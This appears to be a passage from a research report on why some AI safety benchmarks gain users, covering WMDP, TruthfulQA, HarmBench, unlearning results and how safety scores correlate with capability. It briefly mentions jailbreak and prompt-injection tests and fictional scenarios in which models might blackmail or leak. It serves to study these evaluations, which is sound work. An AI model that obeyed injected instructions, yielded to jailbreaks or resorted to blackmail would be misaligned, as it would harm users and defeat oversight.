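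A benchmark can also be only partly compatible. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers troubleshooting in virology labs, includes questions with images, but xAI ran only the text questions for its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). In a Center for AI Safety essay, Hendrycks and Woodside advise against combining reinforcement learning, language and vision in one benchmark, because few researchers have skills in all three. They also warn that some companies ban widely used software packages, so a benchmark that depends on a banned package can lose part of its audience.

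### What a benchmark needs from a model

| Interface | What the model supplies | What else researchers need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | The probability of a given piece of text | Access to the model's numerical output | CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias |
| Generated text | A written response | A way to grade it | HarmBench |
| Tool use | A series of actions, such as running commands | An isolated environment and a program that carries out the actions | AgentDojo |
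| Reinforcement-learning environment | An action at every step, usually from an agent trained in that environment | A simulator and enough computing to train the agent | Safety Gym |

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is what makes the first interface possible. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe the usual calculation. They develop lm-evaluation-harness, the evaluation framework of the research group EleutherAI. For an answer y of m tokens that follows a question x, the software adds up the log probability of each token, given everything before it:

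log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The answer with the highest total log probability counts as the model's choice. The model doesn't have to write anything, so the method works even on models not trained to follow instructions. However, it favours short answers. Suppose one answer is a single token with a probability of 0.20, and another has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The longer answer has a total probability of 0.18, so the shorter one wins. If the software instead divides each total log probability by the number of tokens, the longer answer wins, with a geometric mean of 0.56 per token against 0.20.

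Any chatbot can generate text, but the grader then has to find the answer in it. A rule that extracts one model's answers correctly may miss another's because the format differs slightly. Models that reason at length before answering made this harder. In July 2025, EleutherAI's evaluation harness gained an option to strip out the reasoning, according to *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026).

### Closed models without probabilities

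Companies that offer a model only through an online service decide what the service returns. Biderman and colleagues report that many popular services hide the model's probabilities or restrict them heavily. They cite Anthropic's documentation as an example of hiding them and OpenAI's as an example of restricting them.

Without a model's probabilities, outsiders can't calculate perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts a given text, or run CrowS-Pairs as designed. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score is how often a model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability. A researcher could ask a closed chatbot which sentence it prefers, but this would be a different test because chatbots have learned how to respond to such questions. Only the company that owns a closed model can see its probabilities,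 so nobody can fill in a table that compares the leading models.

Multiple-choice tests were less affected by this change, because an evaluator can ask the model for the letter of its answer. TruthfulQA, for instance, has both a written and a multiple-choice format. However, Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that comparing probabilities and reading a written answer can give different results on the same questions.

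### From trained agents to language models

Older safety environments had a bigger compatibility problem because their makers expected researchers to train a small agent from scratch by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Most people who study AI agents now start with a language model that a company has already trained.

Safety Gym's robot receives sensor readings as numbers and responds with motor commands, so testing a language model on it would require translating both into text. Even with a good translation, the test wouldn't serve the benchmark's purpose, which is to compare training methods, partly by how often the robot runs into hazards while it is still learning. A finished language model isn't learning during the test, so it has no equivalent score.

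Text-based environments are easier to port, and Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI* reports results for Claude and Qwen models from June 2026. Question sets are even easier to port. Many language benchmarks from before 2020 came with training data because researchers were supposed to train a model for each task. Evaluators kept the questions and dropped the training step. Biderman and colleagues find that, among a selection of notable benchmarks, only MMLU and MATH are still commonly run as their original papers describe on today's usual kind of language model.

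It is hard to say how many users the older environments lost for this reason. RobustBench, which accepts only image classifiers, may have similarly lost entrants when researchers moved on to language models. A benchmark maker can't do much about such a shift in interest, though they can fix a broken script.

### WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a safety benchmark that fits existing models and software unusually well. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge, with 1,273 on biosecurity, 408 on chemical security and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Experts removed any questions they considered sensitive, and lawyers checked the rest against US export rules.

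*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces WMDP, a benchmark built partly for research on unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge and keeps the rest. WMDP uses the same format as MMLU. The model sees a question and four options, and the software takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the answer. Each letter is a single token, so the length of the options doesn't bias the comparison. If the probabilities are hidden, an evaluator can ask the model to write the letter. Li, Pan and colleagues ran the questions through lm-evaluation-harness, so a researcher who had already used it to test a model on MMLU needed little extra work to test the model on WMDP.

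MMLU also helps researchers interpret WMDP scores. In unlearning research, a low WMDP score is good, but a broken model also scores low. Biderman and colleagues report that GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, when the software compared the probabilities of the full answers. It scored 26.5% when it had to pick a letter, close to the 25% expected from guessing. An unlearning method that damaged only the ability to pick letters would look like a complete success on WMDP without removing any knowledge. It would also sharply lower the model's MMLU score, because MMLU also requires the model to pick a letter.

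An early version of the WMDP paper compared several unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. These included the paper's own method, CUT, which later versions replaced with RMU. MT-Bench tests whether the model can still hold a conversation.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| After LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 1.00 |
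| After SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% | 7.09 |
| After CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |

LLMU removed more general knowledge than hazardous knowledge and left the model barely able to hold a conversation. CUT brought both WMDP scores close to chance and lowered the MMLU score by only 1.5 points. That drop is small partly because MMLU averages over many subjects. Li, Pan and colleagues found that CUT greatly reduced scores on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to what they wanted to remove. If scores on two of 57 equally large subjects each fell by 30 points, the overall average would fall by only about one point.

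Researchers still use this design. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests a new unlearning method by its scores on WMDP and related MMLU subjects. One of its two models is Zephyr-7B, the documents to unlearn come from WMDP's makers, and RMU is one of the baselines. WMDP therefore gave unlearning researchers a test, training material and a baseline method together, which may have attracted them as much as the format did.

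Companies use WMDP to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a new model has. xAI named it in a draft risk framework, *RMF Draft* (2025), and reported scores for Grok 4 that August. It also reported scores in *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. One of WMDP's authors is listed at xAI, and Hendrycks, another author, has advised the company, so xAI is not fully an outside user. Amazon is a better example. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), none of whom had worked on WMDP, reported scores on its biology and chemistry sections in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*.

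So WMDP is both a target for researchers and a test that companies report at release, which few safety benchmarks are.

### How shared software lowers the cost

A team that wants to run 20 benchmarks on 10 models without shared software may have to write 200 connections, one for each pair of benchmark and model. Shared software reduces this to 30, one for each benchmark and one for each model. Adding another benchmark then takes one new connection instead of ten.

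Lm-evaluation-harness separates the code for models from the definitions of benchmarks. The code for a model has to handle requests for the probability of an answer, the perplexity of a text, and generated text. A benchmark is usually a short configuration file that lists the questions, the prompt and the metric. Once the file for ARC-Easy exists, the file for ARC's harder questions takes three lines.

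Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, also has components for tool use, long conversations and grading by another model. xAI used it to test Grok 4 on Cybench's hacking exercises. The institute's companion collection, *Inspect Evals*, lets users install many benchmarks together and run each with a single command. The collection had dozens of benchmarks when Allaire introduced it in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, and now has over 200, according to the institute's *Inspect* page.

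A framework also settles details that papers leave out, and these can matter more than the differences between models. On ARC's harder questions, Mistral-7B beat Llama-2-7B by 7 points when the software compared full answers and by 30 when the models picked letters. Biderman and colleagues prefer whatever procedure model developers agree on, followed by the benchmark makers' own code. They reason that developers are hard to influence, often don't let others test their models, and tend to have the best idea of how to test new ones. A maker whose benchmark gets into the harness may therefore gain users but lose some control over how they run it.

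### Whether inclusion brings users

According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval* page, the evaluation framework has been used in hundreds of papers, and dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, run it internally. These figures don't show whether a particular benchmark gained users by being added to the framework.

A benchmark may also be popular before evaluation software includes it. When Abbas and colleagues choose benchmarks for Inspect Evals, they look for ones that are well established, have citations and come from major companies or academic groups. A benchmark that meets those criteria would probably have had more users than average even if it hadn't been included. They also add benchmarks in the areas they cover least, and those would be better evidence of whether inclusion increases use. If published results on those benchmarks became more common after they were added, and results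 on similar benchmarks outside the collection didn't, inclusion probably helped.

Inclusion in evaluation software also makes the usual measures of uptake less reliable. WMDP's repository had 121 stars around the middle of 2025, while lm-evaluation-harness had 9,961 that September. Researchers can run WMDP through the harness without visiting WMDP's repository, so the repository's stars probably understate the benchmark's use. An aggregator's page on *WMDP* gives 25,671 downloads of the questions but doesn't state the period, and it lists only nine papers that use them. Download counts can also include the same person many times.

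Incompatibility probably deters researchers more than compatibility attracts them. A benchmark that needs hidden probabilities or a specially trained robot loses most of its potential users. But any benchmark made up of written prompts can run on nearly every current model, and the evaluation software Inspect alone offers over 200 evaluations, so compatibility gives a new benchmark little advantage over most competitors.

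### Tests shaped like last year's models

The main objection to designing for compatibility is that it rewards tests that suit existing models. When models improve, researchers may keep using these tests for convenience, even if the tests no longer measure much. Abbas and colleagues raise a related worry about their own collection, that everyone may end up running the same evaluations and missing the same things.

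Amazon's results show this happening to part of WMDP. Krishna and colleagues compared Nova 2.0 Lite with two older Amazon models on WMDP and on three tests of practical lab work.

| Benchmark | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| WMDP-Chem | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in lab procedures) | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| BioLP-bench (lab protocols) | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
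| VCT (virology troubleshooting) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

On WMDP-Bio, Nova 2.0 Lite looks no more knowledgeable than Nova 1.0 Pro, but it scores about twice as high on VCT and BioLP-bench. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, so the scores of two models tested independently must differ by about three points for the gap to be significant, and the benchmark doesn't clearly separate the Nova models. In 2024, the same questions separated Zephyr-7B from the larger Yi-34B by 11 points. A safety team that relied on WMDP-Bio alone would have missed most of the Nova models' improvement in practical biology, which is arguably the more worrying kind.

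WMDP-Chem still separates the Nova models, so the multiple-choice format isn't the only problem. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, the WMDP-Cyber score also rose from 83.2% to 90.1%, while the biology score fell from 90.9% to 90.0%. The biology questions may have become too easy.

Compatible tests don't necessarily keep newer ones out of a report, since an old test that takes one command to run can stay alongside them. Amazon and xAI both report WMDP with harder tests, and Abbas and colleagues prefer benchmarks in which a model carries out a task to ones in which it only answers questions.

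WMDP-Bio is still useful to unlearning researchers, and will be for as long as they use models like Zephyr-7B, which scored about 40 percentage points above guessing before unlearning. Many of these researchers need a model that is small enough to retrain repeatedly and open enough to alter.

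## A link to capability progress

In 2024, Yi-34B scored higher than Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions without being trained for the test, because it knew more about most subjects. Many researchers spend their careers improving models' general capabilities. A safety benchmark connected to that work might attract them even if they have little interest in safety.

### Three kinds of link

| Link | What it means | Example |
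|---|---|---|
| Score link | More able models get better scores even if nobody works on the benchmark | TruthfulQA, where better-informed models repeat fewer falsehoods |
| Usefulness link | Work to improve the score also makes a model more useful | AgentDojo, because customers can trust an agent with their email if it resists prompt injection |
| Topic link | Capability researchers already value the subject | Cybench, because hacking exercises test programming skill |

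The medicine test has a score link on its six ordinary questions because a more able model will answer more of them correctly. A more able model won't necessarily refuse the four poisoning questions more often. Work on those questions could still have a usefulness link if it taught the model to tell a poisoner from a worried parent, because the model could then refuse fewer harmless requests.

### The argument that a link attracts researchers

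1. Most AI researchers work on making models more able.
2. They use a benchmark when a good score lets them claim something that they, their readers or their managers value.
3. If a safety benchmark has a link to capability, their ordinary work will produce good scores on it.
4. They will therefore use it whether or not they care about safety.

Wei provides most of the evidence for the second premise. Each of the five successful evals in his essay had a prominent paper that claimed a victory on it. The paper on the language model BERT did this for GLUE, the Minerva paper for MATH, and the Codex paper for the coding test HumanEval. Wei also recommends getting managers to value an eval, because they will then ask their staff to run it.

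The third premise depends on whether a benchmark is linked to capability progress by its topic or only by its scores. Wei says successful evals often measure things "central to intelligence", such as language understanding or mathematics. Larger models did better on BIG-Bench Hard's tasks about films and brackets, but he thinks researchers still had little reason to care about them.

A topic can also be too specialised. Wei made a benchmark of microscope images of diseased tissue, which got only 40 citations and didn't catch on outside medical image analysis. But interest in a topic can grow after a benchmark comes out. Wei believes many more people became interested in models that write code after Codex and GitHub Copilot succeeded.

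Even if all the premises are true, they explain only why capability researchers would use a safety benchmark. Safety teams and academics who study jailbreaks can be interested in a benchmark that has no link to capability.

### Measuring the score link

The score link is the only one of the three that anyone has measured across many benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured it for common safety benchmarks. The title is the researchers' word for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety.

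The analysis started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. These scores form a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Each column was rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for more than the others.

Next they found the first principal component, which is the set of weights that spreads the models out as much as possible (the squares of the weights must add up to 1). Model i's capability score is the weighted sum of its rescaled results:

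cᵢ = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. Finally, Ren and colleagues ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversed any score for which higher meant less safe, and calculated the rank correlation between safety and capability. If no two models tie, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

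Here is a small invented example with four models and two capability tests.

| Model | Exam | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Refusal under attack | Hazardous questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | −1.65 | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 40% | −0.45 | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 0.07 | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| D | 80% | 70% | 2.03 | 60% | 60% | 75% |

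The exam scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15.8, so A's 40 becomes −1.26. Its maths score becomes −1.07 in the same way. With only two tests that correlate positively, the weights are always equal, at about 0.71 each. A's capability score is therefore 0.71 × (−1.26 − 1.07), or about −1.65.

From least to most able, the models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on truthfulness. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. For refusal, they add up to 14, so ρ = −0.4. More able models answer more of the hazardous questions correctly, which gives a correlation of 1, but a right answer counts as unsafe, so the score is reversed and the correlation becomes −1.

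Four models are far too few for a real study. Even if truthfulness were unrelated to capability, a correlation of 0.8 or more would occur by chance one time in six. With 26 models, a correlation needs to be about 0.39 in either direction to be statistically significant.

### The results for models of 2024

Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis for 27 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as chatbots. The study's percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because its most capable chat models were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B.

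| Benchmark | What a high score means | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% | 70% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Rejects common falsehoods | 81% | 70% |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions | 78% | 80% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answers correctly when the text gives the answer | 77% | 84% |
| HarmBench, direct requests | Refuses harmful requests | −18% | −66% |
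| HarmBench, three kinds of attack | Refuses despite a jailbreak | −28% to −43% | −62% to −79% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Doesn't fill gaps with stereotypes | −37% | 31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does little harm in text-based games | −50% | −48% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just agree with the user | −67% | −66% |
| WMDP, three sections | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −81% to −88% | −88% to −93% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested are closely tied to general ability. They treat a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

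WMDP's correlations with general ability are negative because its score is reversed. More able models answer more of its questions correctly, so without the reversal the correlations would be +81% to +88%. WMDP therefore tracks general ability about as closely as TruthfulQA does, but a more able new model gets a worse score on it.

The figures near the middle of the table are less certain. BBQ's −37% and two of the three results for attacks are not statistically significant. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because eight of the 26 chat models belong to one family, Qwen 1.5.

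How a benchmark is scored can affect its correlation with capability as much as its subject does. When chat models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, the correlation was 33% if the judge considered only truth, because a model could pass by answering "I have no comment." It was 73% if answers also had to be informative.

### Whether the results hold for newer models

A safety benchmark's correlation with capability across existing models partly reflects their developers' choices. If the companies with the most capable models also do the most safety training, the benchmark will correlate with capability even if capability has no effect on safety. If those companies started removing hazardous knowledge before release, WMDP's correlation could become positive without any change to its questions. A researcher could also raise or lower a correlation by choosing which models to include. Ren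 and colleagues accept that these correlations can change and recommend rechecking them as training methods develop.

The choice of a principal component matters less, because a plain average of the rescaled capability results would probably rank the models in much the same order, and does rank them identically in the four-model example. A more serious limitation is that a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. If each new model improved by a tenth of a point, the correlation would be perfect, but the gain would be too small for a company to advertise. Ren and colleagues therefore also measured how steeply scores changed with ability, and found that MACHIAVELLI's hardly changed.

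Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed update in *Safety, or Just Capability?* They measured ability with MMLU and GPQA, starting with models from 2024 and 2025 and then adding others.

| Safety measure | Models | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests under jailbreaks | 21 | 0.08 |
| The same, with more models | 41 | 0.34 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | 21 | −0.44 |
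| The same, with more models | 40 | −0.16 |

The jailbreak figure for 41 models is positive, while Ren and colleagues' figures for attacks were all negative. Better safety training of the most able models could explain the change, but the two studies used different prompts and attacks. The 0.34 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60, and neither change in the table is significant.

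Wang and colleagues also found that small samples of models can mislead. Two of their safety measures had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

A model's safety seems to depend more on its developer than on its general ability. Wang and colleagues compared models from the same company and found that more able models were safer at some companies and less safe at others. After they adjusted for ability, the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in ranks on the blackmail scenarios and more than half on the jailbreaks.

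Other recent studies mostly find weak links too. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's safety and its Chatbot Arena rating. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human-rights benchmark tested on 15 models, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) interprets its results for 18 models as evidence that better reasoning can erode safety. But the Claude models, which it counts among the leading models, did very well on safety, so the trade-off can't be strict.

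Safety benchmarks measure different things, so there may be no general answer to whether their scores follow capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight widely used safety benchmarks, with up to 192 models. A single trait explained only 47% of the variation in results, and the researchers settled on three traits. Two of these, truthfulness and strictness about refusing, had a correlation of just 0.01, so they can't both follow general ability closely. If truthfulness still had a correlation of 0.81 with general ability, strictness could have a correlation with ability of at most about 0.6, positive or negative.

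### Score links and uptake

TruthfulQA supports the idea that a benchmark attracts users when its scores rise with model capability. Its scores had an 81% correlation with capability, and it appeared in more of the model releases that Röttger and colleagues examined than any other open safety dataset.

Outside researchers use some safety benchmarks even though scores don't improve with model capability. In 2024, more capable chat models tended to score slightly worse on HarmBench, a refusal test, yet Stanford included it in HELM Safety and ran it on 81 models. More capable models did much worse on WMDP when its score was reversed so that higher meant safer, and both unlearning researchers and companies use it.

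BBQ, which came second in the count of releases, looks like another counterexample, though a less clear one. Its ambiguous questions leave out the information needed to answer. For instance, a question might mention a 70-year-old and a 20-year-old and ask which of them couldn't use a phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The disambiguated version adds the missing fact, which makes it mostly a reading test, and its correlation with ability was 77%. BBQ includes these disambiguated questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on them as a safety measure in its report on the Gemma models. Some of BBQ's popularity could therefore come from the half whose scores do correlate with ability.

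These cases show that researchers will use a benchmark even if its scores aren't linked to capabilities, but such a link could still encourage use. Testing this would require correlations for benchmarks that few people use, and Ren and colleagues deliberately studied common ones. MACHIAVELLI is an exception, with little use and a correlation of −50%. That is close to HarmBench's −43% under one of the attacks, so the link to capabilities can't explain much of the difference in their uptake.

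### What companies and researchers say they want

Interviews suggest that companies care whether an evaluation is commercially useful. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* includes interviews with ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The first two reasons are close to commercial usefulness, but regulation could make a company run a test that does nothing for its product.

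Reputation is another motive. Interviewees said companies test heavily for toxic and other sensitive content because they fear embarrassment, and because such content is easier to define and measure than most social harms. One said bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down because of the political climate. The release reports fit these accounts, as they covered sensitive content more consistently than any other subject, while Meta, Google and Anthropic all gave less detail about bias over successive releases. A question set like BBQ doesn't change between releases, so its design can't explain the decline in reporting.

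A company that mainly wants good publicity has a reason to prefer safety benchmarks on which more capable models tend to score higher, since each new model will probably beat the last. One of the five benchmark makers interviewed by Li and colleagues thought companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks for public relations. He said a bad score has no clear consequences and a good one lets a company say its product is fine. Ren and colleagues make the same accusation. They add that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to win grants, and that people tend to accept anything from a well-known safety team as safety research. They don't measure how common any of this is.

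Companies also publish results that make their models look more dangerous, so publicity can't be the whole explanation. xAI, for example, published results showing that Grok 4.6 beat Grok 4.5 on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which names TruthfulQA, BBQ and WMDP together. The developer says it uses public benchmarks because they have broad coverage and make published models easy to compare. In the 2024 figures, the correlations for those three benchmarks ranged from +81% to −88%.

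The table below compares all three links with uptake. Nobody has measured usefulness or topic links, so those two columns are rough judgements.

| Benchmark | Score link | Usefulness link | Topic link | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Strong | Yes | Yes | 8 of 29 releases |
| BBQ | On half the questions | Weak | Weak | 6 of 29 releases |
| HarmBench | None, or slightly negative | Weak | Weak | 81 models in HELM Safety |
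| WMDP | Strongly negative | No | Yes | Unlearning research; xAI and Amazon reports |
| AgentDojo | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Grok 4 report |
| MACHIAVELLI | Negative | Weak | Weak | Little |

A topic link predicts use slightly better than the other two, because all three benchmarks that have one are in use. But HarmBench has many more users than MACHIAVELLI, even though it has no more of a link. Companies have another reason to test hacking and biology, since their safety policies often depend on whether a model has dangerous skills in those subjects. It is hard to tell whether they would run Cybench or WMDP just because the topics interest capability researchers.

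It is also easy to find a link to capability, through usefulness or topic, after a benchmark has succeeded. If HarmBench had a stronger reputation among capability researchers, someone could explain it by saying that a well-behaved model is more useful. Researchers could test this more fairly by having people rate each benchmark's link without knowing how widely the benchmark is used, then comparing the ratings with uptake.

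### The cost of a score link

A benchmark whose scores improve with scale can attract many users without getting any of them to work on safety. GPQA is the clearest example. Its hard questions were meant to help researchers study scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors do. Developers now use it mostly as a test of scientific reasoning. Its scores have a 78% correlation with capability, so a company can raise its score by training a larger model, but the score doesn't measure whether people can supervise that model.

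Ren and colleagues want safety benchmarks to measure "differential progress", meaning improvements in safety beyond those that come with general ability. They argue that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that don't shrink as models grow. This doesn't make TruthfulQA a bad measure of truthfulness. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods because it knows more is still more truthful, but it would probably have improved without a safety benchmark.

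(Several of the study's authors had helped make WMDP, HarmBench or MACHIAVELLI, which all come out well by this standard. So their choice of standard isn't entirely disinterested, although Hendrycks also helped make ETHICS, which comes out badly.)

Benchmark makers can sometimes remove a score link by changing the metric. Calibration is a good example. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% confident, while another is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common metric, averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

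- First model: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09
- Second model: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

The Brier score can make one model look much better calibrated than another when it is only more accurate. A metric that isolates calibration, by comparing stated confidence with actual accuracy, gives both models an error of 0. Across the chat models' answers to MMLU, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the metric that isolates calibration.

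Asking people to use a benchmark properly works less well. Benchmark makers could tell users to compare safety methods only on the same underlying model, so that differences in ability can't affect the result, but Ren and colleagues say researchers have often ignored such rules. For example, early work on image classifiers' robustness to blur and noise used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later researchers gradually moved to metrics that didn't.

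A low correlation with ability doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, since random scores would also have a low correlation. Benchmark developers also need to show that their scores predict something else about safety. Wang and colleagues did this for AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. After they adjusted for ability, its scores correlated at 0.72 with refusal in their separate jailbreak test. However, the interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97), and both tests measure willingness to help with harm.

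The trade-off between attracting researchers and measuring safety is probably milder than it seems. HarmBench and WMDP attracted users even though their scores don't rise with general capability, so a benchmark maker who removes that link may not lose many users. Those most likely to leave want a score that goes up with every new model, and their work contributed little to safety.

Linking a benchmark to usefulness looks like a better way to attract companies, because it gives them a reason to work on the problem itself. For prompt injection, that work can be different from making models more capable. In Wang and colleagues' published results for 18 models, resistance to injected instructions has a rank correlation of only about 0.29 with GPQA scores. But companies will choose safety problems by their commercial value. They have good reason to stop agents from obeying instructions in a stranger's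 email, and less reason to stop a chatbot from agreeing with its users, who may enjoy it.

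## Two widely used cases: TruthfulQA and refusal tests

TruthfulQA and the tests of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests are among the few safety benchmarks with many outside users. TruthfulQA appeared in eight of the 29 model releases that Röttger and colleagues examined. AdvBench, the oldest of the main refusal tests, was used mostly by academics who study jailbreaks. Both have serious documented faults, and other researchers have built improved versions, so the two cases also help show whether a better design is enough to displace a popular benchmark.

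### TruthfulQA's two versions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The right answer is nothing in particular, but GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. To make the test hard, Lin and colleagues tried their early questions on the largest GPT-3 model and threw out those it consistently got right. That left 437 questions, and they wrote another 380 without trying them on the model.

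In the main version of TruthfulQA, the model writes an answer and a person judges whether it is true. Because "No comment" counts as true, a person also judges whether the answer is informative. The best GPT-3 setup gave truthful answers 58% of the time, but answers that were both truthful and informative only 21% of the time. A human participant scored 94% and 87%.

Human judges are expensive, so Lin and colleagues also trained a smaller GPT-3 model to judge answers. Its verdicts matched people's on 90–96% of answers from models left out of its training data. But training it required OpenAI's paid service, which made the version with written answers awkward for anyone who just wanted a score.

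The multiple-choice version uses the same questions, and software calculates the probability the model assigns to each of several true and false answers. The score for a question is the true answers' share of the total probability. If two true answers have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and three false ones have 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the model scores 0.3 out of 0.8, or 0.375. A variant called MC1 has only one true answer per question and gives the model a point if that answer is the most probable. If the only true answer in this example were the one with 0.2, the model would get no point, because a false answer has 0.3.

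### Why multiple choice spread

TruthfulQA's written-answer and multiple-choice versions share the same authors, topic and questions, so comparing their use is close to a controlled experiment on format. Outside researchers favored multiple choice. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all tested models on TruthfulQA soon after its release. Anthropic and OpenAI had people judge written answers from their largest models, but outside groups used multiple choice when they wanted results for a whole range of model sizes. Lin and colleagues say this is because software can grade multiple choice cheaply.

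(OpenAI was not entirely an outside user. Hilton worked there and was an author of both of the OpenAI papers involved.)

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report also used the multiple-choice version. Around the start of 2025, when TruthfulQA had about 1,300 citations, a Google Scholar search found 202 results that mentioned it together with one of its multiple-choice variants. These counts give only a rough idea of use.

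Changing the format changed three of the five proposed features at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The multiple-choice version was easier to run than the written one, gave one number instead of two, and worked with the shared software that already ran tests like MMLU. The early users' behaviour suggests that ease of running mattered most.

The widely used multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA is probably a worse measure than the version with written answers. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) found that model judges' verdicts on written answers matched human judgements more closely than multiple-choice scores did.

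### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face opened its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the company's researchers had tried to reproduce published scores for several models and found it nearly impossible, so they ran every model the same way, using EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness. The first version included multiple-choice TruthfulQA alongside MMLU and other capability tests, so by 2023 TruthfulQA was in both the shared software and the ranking. Several leading companies had already used it in the two years since its release.

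By mid-2024 Hugging Face had evaluated about 7,400 models. Human judges could not have scored the written version of TruthfulQA on this scale. At one minute per answer, one person would need almost 14 hours to judge a model's 817 answers, and about 100,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work, to judge all 7,400 models.

Most people who submitted a model presumably had no special interest in truthfulness, but they wanted a high overall rank, which gave them a reason to raise their TruthfulQA scores. The questions also ended up in some of the datasets that developers used for fine-tuning. Hugging Face gave this contamination as a reason for dropping the benchmark when it replaced all its tests in June 2024. Some models moved by up to 50 places in the new ranking. Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201* says the most likely cause is that their developers had overfitted them to the old tests or trained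 them on the questions.

None of the six replacement benchmarks measures truthfulness or any other aspect of safety. Hugging Face evaluated more than 11,000 models, the later ones without TruthfulQA, and has since archived the leaderboard.

Current use of TruthfulQA looks modest. In September 2026, a ranking on the site llm-stats listed only 18 models. The top model that May was Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, a small open model from IBM, so the strongest models were evidently missing. Shared evaluation software still includes the benchmark, though.

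### Answers that can be guessed without the question

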